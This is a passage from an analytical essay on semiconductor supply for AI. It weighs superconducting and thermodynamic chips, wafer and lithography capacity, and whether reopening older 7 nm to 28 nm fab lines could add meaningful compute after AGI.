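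Memory is a harder problem. *Superconducting Pulse Conserving Logic and Josephson-SRAM* (2023) presents a superconducting version of SRAM. If each bit took six junctions, like the six transistors in an ordinary SRAM cell, a maximum-size die would hold about 70 megabytes at the planned density. Storing a trillion 4-bit weights would then take nearly 120 wafers, four times as many as with Groq's first chip. Large models would therefore have to stay in DRAM, perhaps cooled to 77 K with liquid nitrogen, where removing a watt of heat takes only around 10 W of power.

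Data then has to cross between the DRAM and the 4 K processor. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024) cites a link that sends data through a superconducting cable using 0.005 picojoules per bit. If all of that energy turned into heat at 4 K, the link would use 1.5 picojoules per bit including cooling, several times what a link across a silicon interposer uses.

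Each chip in the shoebox design would do 20 PFLOP/s, eight times as much as a B200, which reads its HBM at 8 terabytes a second. To keep the same ratio of bandwidth to compute, each chip would need 64 terabytes a second. At 1.5 picojoules a bit, 1,000 chips would use about 770 kW on these links alone, more than twice the 340 kW implied for the whole machine. Either the links must improve a great deal or the chips must reuse each piece of data many more times than GPUs do.

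Links to room temperature have two further problems. A 1-millivolt pulse is far too weak to switch a transistor, so the signal needs amplifiers, which produce heat. Metal cables also conduct heat inwards. imec (2026) plans optical links and cold transistor circuits, which could help with both problems, but its programme has only a little over 25 people.

Before a scenario could count on superconducting compute, its developers would have to show, in this order:

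1. a complete processor doing matrix multiplication at tens of gigahertz, since the published tests cover separate parts;
2. the planned density on large dies, with enough of them working;
3. a memory system that can feed such a processor, whether in cold SRAM or DRAM;
4. a real model running on the whole system, with electricity measured at the wall and including the refrigerator, and a clear win over the GPUs then on sale;
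5. production of these chips in an ordinary fab, in volume.

### Computing with noise

Transistors that are almost switched off carry very small currents, which fluctuate because the electrons arrive at irregular intervals. Digital designers use enough voltage to make this noise negligible. Extropic, an American start-up, instead amplifies it into a signal that jumps at random between high and low, using a circuit it calls a pbit. A control voltage sets how often the output is high.

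Extropic (2025) explains how pbits work together. Each one can take the value +1 or −1, and wires connect it to its neighbours. A pbit adds up its neighbours' values, each multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the total *s* sets its odds:

probability of +1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose two pbits, each either +1 or −1, share a connection of strength 1. When one updates, it takes the other's value about 73% of the time, so if they take turns updating, they agree that often. A larger grid updated this way also produces some patterns more often than others. Training adjusts the connections until the common patterns resemble the training data, and reading out the grid then gives a new random example. Updating the pbits in turn is called Gibbs sampling, and the grid is a Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network from the 1980s.

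Thermodynamic processors suit models that generate data through many random steps. Diffusion models, which produce most AI images, start with noise and remove it gradually. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) notes that they alternate between running a neural network and drawing random samples, and that efficient sampling would let each random step do more of the denoising. A transformer makes only one random choice per token, when it picks the next token from a list of probabilities. In the earlier trillion-parameter example, about 64 billion exact operations come before that choice, so a faster random-number generator would save almost nothing.

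### Extropic's 10,000-fold estimate

In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (October 2025), Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, a team mostly from Extropic, estimated how much energy such a chip would save. One large Boltzmann machine generates images poorly because, once it has learned two very different kinds of picture, it rarely moves from one to the other. The team therefore chained up to eight smaller machines, each removing some of the noise.

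The task was to generate black-and-white images of clothing like those in Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset. Each machine had 4,900 pbits with up to 12 connections each and updated them 250 times. Based on an energy model, each machine would use about 1.6 nanojoules, so an image made with eight machines would take about 13 nanojoules. The GPU baseline was Nvidia's A100 running several image generators, including a VAE, a small network that makes an image in one pass. The GPU was estimated to use about 10,000 times as much energy as the machines.

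The result depends heavily on the baseline. The team scored images by FID, which measures how much they differ from real ones, so lower is better. Its own models typically scored about 28, and the closest VAE scored 27.4. The table compares that VAE with the eight-machine chain. The last two rows extend the paper's calculation to lower precision, assuming that this would not worsen the VAE's images.

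| GPU baseline | Energy per image | Ratio to the simulated chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100, measured | 150 µJ | 12,000 |
| A100, at peak FP32 speed | 40 µJ | 3,000 |
| A100, at peak FP16 speed | 2.5 µJ | 200 |
| B200, at peak FP8 speed | 0.5 µJ | 40 |

The last three rows assume peak speed, so the true ratios would be higher. But Jelinčič and colleagues say that their model of the new chip almost certainly underestimates its energy use, and that estimates from such models are usually within a factor of ten of those from a detailed design. The gain could still be large, but 10,000 is close to the most favourable estimate.

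The team simulated the whole system on GPUs and built only the random-bit circuit. It has about 10 transistors, occupies 3 by 3 micrometres, and produces around 10 million random bits a second at 350 attojoules each. That is about a fifth of the energy that the model assigns to each pbit update. The team calculated the rest of that energy, which goes to adding up neighbours' values, distributing the clock and sending results. The study appeared in a journal in 2026. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* notes that scaling to larger AI workloads remains unsolved.

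Colour photographs were harder. The team added a small neural network to translate between pictures and pbits, and reached an FID of about 60 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour images. Good generators score below 3. The added network was about a tenth the size of the one in a conventional generator with an equally poor score. Adding more pbits could make the results worse unless each pbit also had more connections.

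### The 2026 chips

Extropic's next chip, the Z1, has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours, on a die less than 12 mm wide. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) says the company has finished the design and sent it for manufacture, and plans early access in 2027. It gives a sampling rate above 50 MHz and power below 1 W, but no measured benchmark. Those limits allow up to 74 femtojoules per pbit update, 37 times the roughly 2 femtojoules estimated in 2025. The actual energy may be much lower, and measuring it would be the simplest test of the energy model.

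Extropic (2026) says the chips can use mature nodes with spare capacity in the United States, and that two versions of its earlier prototype, made at different fabs, both worked. The manufacturing claim is plausible because the circuits are small and use only ordinary transistors. The US Commerce Department signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to $75 million to help move production to an American foundry.

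Extropic has also tried to run something closer to a language model. *Z1T* (2026) describes networks in which each output has only four inputs, attention is simplified, and a conventional chip handles the steps that pbits cannot do. The Z1 represents ordinary numbers by averaging many random samples, and accuracy improves slowly as samples are added. Getting a value right to within half a step takes about 256 samples with 16 levels and about 65,000 with 256 levels.

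At 2 femtojoules a sample, a 4-bit output that does the work of four multiplications and additions would use about 0.5 picojoules. A Blackwell GPU at its peak needs about 1 picojoule for the same work. The gain Extropic estimates, more than 100 times the energy efficiency of an H100, must therefore come mostly from avoiding memory traffic and from GPUs running below their peak.

Capacity is also a problem. A Z1 has about 2.2 million connections, so a trillion weights would take about 460,000 chips, or more than 1,000 wafers. Extropic's floorplan lists only 215,904 adjustable connection strengths, about a tenth as many. If that figure is right, it would take ten times as many wafers.

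Other groups are building similar machines. Normal Computing, another American start-up, makes chips whose circuits vibrate like connected springs, and uses the vibrations to invert matrices (Communications of the ACM). Its target for its first chip, CN101, is up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency on selected tasks. But language models need almost no matrix inversion, which also limits the use of Peking University's analog solver for them. Normal Computing also criticises pbits because customers would have to train new models for them. The company is a rival of Extropic, but Extropic's own work with Z1T supports the criticism. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine that uses more than one chip, whereas earlier ones were limited to a single chip.

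For thermodynamic chips, the evidence would have to come in this order:

1. measurements from a Z1 showing that it draws correct samples at close to the predicted energy;
2. a win over a current GPU running a well-optimised, low-precision model on the same images;
3. a model trained for these chips that does work people now pay for, such as writing code, about as well as a transformer;
4. an energy saving that remains after counting the conventional processors and memory beside the pbits;
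5. a way to store large models on far fewer wafers.

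## How fast each route could add compute after AGI

Superconducting and thermodynamic chips would need years of further proof before anyone could build them in volume. An existing 7 nm line could start making AI chips as soon as it had a design and enough memory to go with the dies. After AGI, that head start could matter more than chip quality, because in most scenarios the economy is growing very quickly by then.

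### What the scenarios assume about chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software. It can do the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories make better chips. And AI with robots can build more factories. Forethought expects the loops to start in that order because each has a longer delay than the one before. Training a new model takes about three months, bringing new technology into a fab and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a fab takes years.

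Chip production is therefore the slowest loop to start, but Forethought thinks it is the most likely to keep accelerating on its own, with an 80% chance compared with 65% for chip technology and 50% for software. If robots can build everything a factory needs, doubling the number of robots doubles output.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how far the loops could go. They think chip production could grow about 300,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, with AI chips taking 100 times their present share of electricity and solar power supplying 3,000 times today's energy. They also think chips of the current kind could eventually do about 200 times as much computation per joule as they do now. Both limits are about energy, and older nodes use more of it per operation, so they could only be useful long before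 the world came near the limits.

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and finds that physical output could double roughly every year with no new technology. Growth would be slower at the start, because the economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. The first doubling of overall output would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

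*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer post that uses the same method, tests what happens if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much compute. With factories running around the clock, the doubling time rises only from 0.9 to 1.5 years. This is some of the best support for using older nodes, since even the 28 nm chip in the earlier cost comparison cost only about eight times as much to own and run as the 3 nm one. But the model treats compute as a good bought at a price, like any other, with no limit on how many chips the world's fabs can make in a year.

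### Why fabs are slow

Epoch AI puts the lead time at about two years for a major fab upgrade and four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. A very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years. American fabs took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, and permits and the ramp-up to full production add to that. Waiting for equipment, mostly from ASML, accounts for 12 to 18 months of the two years an upgrade takes.

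From these figures, Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. It also expected investors to expand in cautious steps, which looks too pessimistic, since Patel put the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at about $600 billion. Its lead-time estimates look more accurate, since TSMC lacks finished cleanrooms.

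Much of the delay is physical, and cleverer engineers can't remove it. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. A wafer spends months in a leading-edge fab, and engineers raise yield by running wafers, finding the defects, adjusting the process and running more. AGI would speed up the analysis between runs, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. If AGI raised the growth of advanced chip capacity from the 14% a year that the industry association SEMI forecasts to 18%, the world would have only 11% more of that capacity after three years than without AGI.

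Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, takes the opposite view in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He says ASML and TSMC expand far more slowly than they could because a glut would ruin them and skilled staff take time to train. After AGI, he argues, demand would be certain and skilled labor unlimited. He was right that TSMC was underestimating demand. In 2023 it expected AI chips to provide a percentage of its revenue in the teens within five years, and by 2026 Nvidia was its largest customer. But a wafer takes months to process, and certain demand doesn't shorten that time.

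None of these accounts compares older nodes with new ones. Forethought assumes that more chips means new fabs, Binder's model has a single compute sector, and Epoch AI's lead times are for the leading edge. Shulman comes closest, saying that a fast-growing economy would prefer designs it can make quickly, even if they are less efficient over ten years.

The physical delays are an argument for older nodes. A 7 nm line that has run for years has its building and machines, and its engineers have already found most causes of low yield.

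### How many logic wafers there are

SEMI (2025) forecast that the world's 300 mm fabs could process 11.1 million wafers a month by 2028, after growing 7% a year. That implies about 9.7 million in 2026. SEMI also forecast that capacity for processes at 7 nm and below would grow from 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026 to 1.4 million in 2028.

Memory takes a large part of the total. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), forecast that the Chinese firm CXMT would process 257,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2026, just under 15% of the world total, which implies world output of about 1.75 million wafers a month. The table uses an assumed 1.5 million for flash memory.

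| 300 mm capacity in 2026 | Wafers a month |
|---|---|
| Total | 9.7 million |
| DRAM | 1.75 million |
| Flash memory (assumed) | 1.5 million |
| Logic at 7 nm and below | 1.16 million |
| Everything else | about 5.3 million |

Only a minority of the wafers in the last row come from 14 nm to 28 nm logic lines. The rest include wafers for image sensors, power chips and analog chips, which are made on lines that cannot make dense logic.

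Monthly wafer capacity in the 7 nm class is also uncertain. Dwarkesh guessed 150,000 wafers. For 2025, SEMI counted 982,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, of which fewer than 200,000 were at 2 nm. Epoch AI's estimate for 3 to 5 nm works out to about 280,000 a month. Subtracting both from SEMI's total leaves roughly 500,000 for the 7 nm class. SEMI and Epoch AI probably don't count the same fabs, so 500,000 is best treated as an upper limit. The calculation below uses 150,000 for every node, and the results scale in proportion to that number.

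### What 150,000 wafers a month would add

The calculation uses compute per wafer and energy per operation for each node. Both figures come from Huawei's Ascend 910C for 7 nm and from Nvidia's Blackwell for the 5 nm family. Compute per wafer at 14 nm comes from Groq's first chip, and the 28 nm figure is that number scaled down by transistor density. Energy per operation at 14 nm and 28 nm is the CloudMatrix figure scaled up by the power ratios used earlier. The calculation assumes a 70% yield at every node, and the power figures exclude cooling.

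One PFLOP/s at one picojoule per operation draws one kilowatt, so:

power per wafer (kW) = compute per wafer (PFLOP/s) × energy per operation (pJ)

| | 28 nm | 14 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per wafer, FP16 (PFLOP/s) | 5.0 | 9.6 | 22 | 52 |
| Energy per operation (pJ) | 7.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Power per wafer (kW) | 39 | 38 | 41 | 42 |
| Compute added a year (million H100s) | 9 | 17 | 39 | 95 |
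| Power drawn by a year's chips (GW) | 70 | 68 | 73 | 76 |
| Power Blackwell would need for that compute (GW) | 7 | 14 | 32 | 76 |

The chips from one wafer add about 40 kW of electrical load, whatever their process node. Older nodes fit fewer transistors on a wafer but use more energy per operation, and the two effects roughly cancel. Using older fabs therefore requires about as much new power per wafer as using new ones but provides much less computing.

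This also helps explain Dwarkesh's figure of 50 to 100 GW. A year's production of 7 nm chips would draw about 73 GW, which is within that range, but would do only as much work as 32 GW of Blackwell systems.

The figures are upper estimates because they assume every wafer becomes AI processors. Patel's ratio of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt of Rubin implies 16 kW per wafer, 2.6 times less than the Blackwell figure. His count includes central processors and networking chips, and he may assume lower yields. If a 7 nm system also needs 2.6 times as many wafers as its AI dies alone, all the totals fall by that factor.

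| 150,000 wafers a month | Compute added a year (million H100s) | Power drawn (GW) | Blackwell power for the same compute (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 3–9 | 27–70 | 3–7 |
| 14 nm | 7–17 | 26–68 | 5–14 |
| 7 nm | 15–39 | 28–73 | 12–32 |

The low end for 7 nm agrees with the earlier estimate of 10 to 16 GW, which discounted 3 nm wafers for density. One set of 7 nm lines could add between two thirds and five thirds of Nvidia's 2026 output, which equals about 23 million H100s.

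The 7 nm lines would add little compared with the 200 GW a year that EUV machines could support in 2030. With Patel's wafer ratio, which the 200 GW figure also uses, they would add 12 GW, or 6% as much. If systems need fewer wafers, as in the upper estimate, the 7 nm lines would add 32 GW, but the EUV ceiling would also rise to about 300 GW, so the share would be only 11%. In terms of compute, both shares would be slightly lower, because Rubin does more per watt than Blackwell.

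The gain is even smaller when measured in EUV machines. If a 7 nm wafer is worth 31–50% of a 3 nm one, the 1.8 million 7 nm wafers made in a year would replace 0.56 to 0.9 million wafers of 3 nm logic. At 20 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer and 590,000 passes a year per machine, exposing those 3 nm wafers would take 19 to 31 machines. ASML may be making about 110 machines a year by 2028, so the 7 nm lines would add as much capacity as roughly two to three months of its output. If machines expose more than the 75 wafers an hour that Patel assumes, the 7 nm lines would match even fewer machines.

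### How many DUV machines it would take

Lines that already make 7 nm chips have their DUV machines. New DUV-only lines would have to buy them. A 3 nm wafer needs about 50 DUV passes in addition to its 20 EUV ones. A 7 nm chip has fewer layers but needs several passes for each of the finest, so 80 DUV passes is a reasonable guess. Suppose a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour, somewhat below the ratings of the newer models, and runs 90% of the time:

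200 wafers/hour × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.58 million passes a year

If each wafer needs 80 passes, one machine can handle about 19,700 wafers a year, or 1,600 a month, so 150,000 wafers a month would take about 91 machines. It would take about 68 machines at 60 passes per wafer and 114 at 100.

Patel says that ASML makes hundreds of DUV machines a year and guesses that China could be making about 100 by 2030. On these assumptions, 100 machines would add capacity for about 165,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. If ASML shipped 300 a year and all went to 7 nm lines, they would add capacity for almost 500,000. DUV machines are therefore unlikely to run short before other inputs do, although leading-edge fabs and memory fabs need many of the same machines.

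China's position is weaker than these numbers suggest. According to Patel, all its 7 nm and 14 nm lines use ASML's DUV machines. He is confident that China will make DUV machines entirely by itself by 2030, but expects it to have only a few working EUV machines by then. Patel and colleagues add that export rules let China buy an older ASML model, the NXT:1980, which can make 7 nm-class logic if a government subsidises the poor yields and low throughput.

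At 7 nm, DUV-only production also needs more etching and deposition tools than EUV production, because multi-patterning repeats those steps. These tools could run short before lithography machines do, since TSMC already reports tight supplies of chipmaking equipment. Public figures on how many etch tools a 7 nm line needs are too scarce to estimate when this might happen.

### What runs short next

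Memory is the first limit on compute from existing lines. According to Patel, a gigawatt of Rubin takes 170,000 DRAM wafers. If 7 nm systems need as much memory for the same compute, matching 12 to 32 GW of Rubin would take 2.1 to 5.4 million DRAM wafers a year, or 10–26% of world output. At about five EUV passes each, those wafers would keep 18 to 46 EUV machines busy, so reopening 7 nm lines would increase memory makers' need for EUV while reducing logic fabs' need for it.

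China is already trying to scale AI compute without leading-edge fabs. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could produce 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. They calculated that Huawei could make more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM. Five million 910Cs would be equivalent to about 3.9 million H100s and draw over 7 GW.

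Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Ascend processors for 2026 is five times the number that the supply of Chinese HBM would allow. It is higher because Huawei had some foreign HBM left and half of the processors are the 950PR, which appears to use ordinary low-power memory instead. Patel and colleagues underestimated how useful such memory would be for reading prompts when they dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. The supply of HBM still limits everything else the chips do.

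Packaging would run short next, though its capacity can expand in a year or two. Electricity would run short soon after. The chips made in a year on the 7 nm lines would draw 28 to 73 GW, while the United States was expected to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026. If power is the limit, operators should use it for newer chips.

New 7 nm fabs face shortages in a different order, starting with cleanrooms. A new building takes two to three years whether or not it will hold EUV machines. TSMC would rather fill any finished cleanroom with 3 nm lines, which bring in more money per square metre. A manufacturer cut off from EUV doesn't have that option, so new DUV-only fabs are much more likely in China than elsewhere.

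SRAM-based designs avoid the memory and packaging shortages. If all 150,000 wafers a month went into chips like Groq's first, which was made on 14 nm, a year's production would be about 92 million working chips. Together they could hold the weights of 42,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model and would draw about 17 GW, not counting servers. Most of their arithmetic capacity would go unused during long conversations, so they would suit large numbers of short, separate jobs.

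### What the old fabs would stop making

Memory has the clearest cost to consumers. Patel says consumer devices such as phones and PCs still use more than half of the world's memory, and that the cost of DRAM for an iPhone has risen from about $50 to about $150. He expects phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, with cheap phones hit hardest. Any HBM for chips made on reopened 7 nm lines would come out of the same supply.

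Making more 7 nm AI chips at SMIC would mean making fewer phone processors. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei could give up some of its own phone chips without leaving China short of them, because Oppo and Xiaomi have theirs made at TSMC.

Some 12 nm and 14 nm lines make parts of HBM4 stacks and server processors. A government that took over those lines to make AI processors might reduce the supply of memory and servers that the AI processors need.

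The Economist's *AI has returned chipmaking to the heart of computer technology* (2024) reports that more than 90% of the world's chip capacity is at 7 nm or older, making chips for everything from televisions to refrigerators. A shortage of these cheap chips can stop production of much more expensive goods. After AGI, a shortage could do even more damage, since robots and the machines that build them would need motor controllers, sensors and power chips from the same fabs.

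### How soon each route could start

Going from circuit description to working chip takes about 18 months by the estimate quoted earlier, and making and packaging the wafers takes about 24 weeks. A new 7 nm AI chip would therefore appear about two years after the decision to make it. If AGI cut the design work to two months, the first chips could arrive in under eight months. A serious fault in the first version would add about 16 weeks for another round of wafers. Fabs could immediately start making an existing design, such as the Ascend's.

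The table gives rough judgements based on these lead times and on how far each technology has come. The times assume little help from AGI, which would mainly shorten design and research.

| Route | Time from decision to volume | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM chips on running 14 nm lines | 6 months to 2 years | Servers, power, suitable work |
| New AI chip on running 7 nm lines | 6 months to 2 years | HBM, packaging, power |
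| Larger packages of older dies | 1–2 years | Packaging lines |
| New DUV-only fabs | 2–4 years | Cleanrooms, etch tools |
| Stacked dies for AI chips | 2–4 years | Bonding machines, yield |
| Analog flash for fixed weights | 3–6 years | Proof on large models |
| Optical, superconducting and thermodynamic processors | 5 years or more, if ever | A large working prototype |

Using a running line for AI chips costs only the products it would have made. Building a new one is a choice between nodes, and how fast the economy is growing affects that choice. If everything doubles in a fixed time, a chip that arrives one doubling late is worth half as much. A new fab on an older node is then the better investment only if it opens earlier by at least:

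years saved = doubling time × log₂(compute per new wafer ÷ compute per old wafer)

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at 1.2 years after including construction delays, scarcer resources and the cost of robots. A 3 nm wafer provides 2 to 3.2 times as much compute as a 7 nm one, so a 7 nm fab would have to open 1.2 to 2.0 years sooner than a 3 nm fab to make up the difference. At peak transistor densities, a 14 nm fab would need a lead of about four years and a 28 nm fab about five. A 7 nm fab might gain a year or two by not waiting for EUV machines and by using a process whose yield problems engineers have already solved, so the choice there is close. The 14 nm and 28 nm fabs would need a lead as long as the four to five years a leading-edge fab takes, so building them for AI makes little sense. These lead times don't account for the extra power that older chips need, which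 makes all three options less attractive.

### Which assumptions decide it

AGI could design a new 7 nm chip quickly and probably get much more compute from each wafer, which would make the first year or two of production on reopened lines more valuable. But Nvidia would also use AGI to improve its 3 nm chips, so most gains would apply to both and leave the 6–11% share about the same. The exceptions are designs that only make sense with spare wafers, such as a separate chip for each AI model.

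**Robot construction.** According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China (six to nine at best) and two years or more in most Western countries. In the closest historical parallels, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, production growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If fab lead times shrank by the same factor, a new leading-edge fab would take roughly two to three and a half years instead of four to five.

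Robots would help DUV-only fabs more than leading-edge ones if ASML still made only about 100 EUV machines a year. Robots could build the shells and cleanrooms for both, but leading-edge fabs would then have to wait for EUV machines. If 300 DUV machines a year went to new 7 nm fabs, each year's machines would add the equivalent of 40 to 104 GW of Blackwell systems to annual production. After three years, the new fabs' production could approach or exceed the ceiling set by EUV supply. This is the strongest case for the older node, but it assumes that memory and packaging keep up and that no other fab needs DUV machines.

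**Abundant power.** The chips from one year's new fabs would draw 93 to 241 GW, and each later year would add more. American power stations generate about 500 GW on average. If that doubled in four years, as Binder expects, the country would gain about 125 GW a year for all uses combined, including the factories that build the robots. So powering the chips would be difficult even in his scenario. Abundant power would clearly make it worthwhile to reopen 7 nm lines, and perhaps 14 nm lines too. If the power supply is fixed, neither is worth reopening as long as newer chips are available to use that power.

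**More EUV machines.** The 7 nm lines would do the work of only 19 to 31 EUV machines, so a modest increase in ASML's output would match them. AGI might find the causes of faults sooner or get more wafers an hour from machines already installed. Speeding up 700 machines by 4% would add as much capacity as 28 new ones. Unlike older logic lines, faster EUV machines would also help memory makers.

A new lithography method that replaced EUV and was easy to build would remove the reason for using older nodes, but it would probably arrive late. Patel says ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s, and going from the laboratory to mass production took another five to seven years. AGI would shorten that, though fabs would still have to install the new machines and learn to use them. If the whole process took three years, lines reopened at the start would by then have been producing chips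 for more than two years, in the period when extra compute was hardest to get. A new DUV-only fab that took two years to build would have been producing them for one year.
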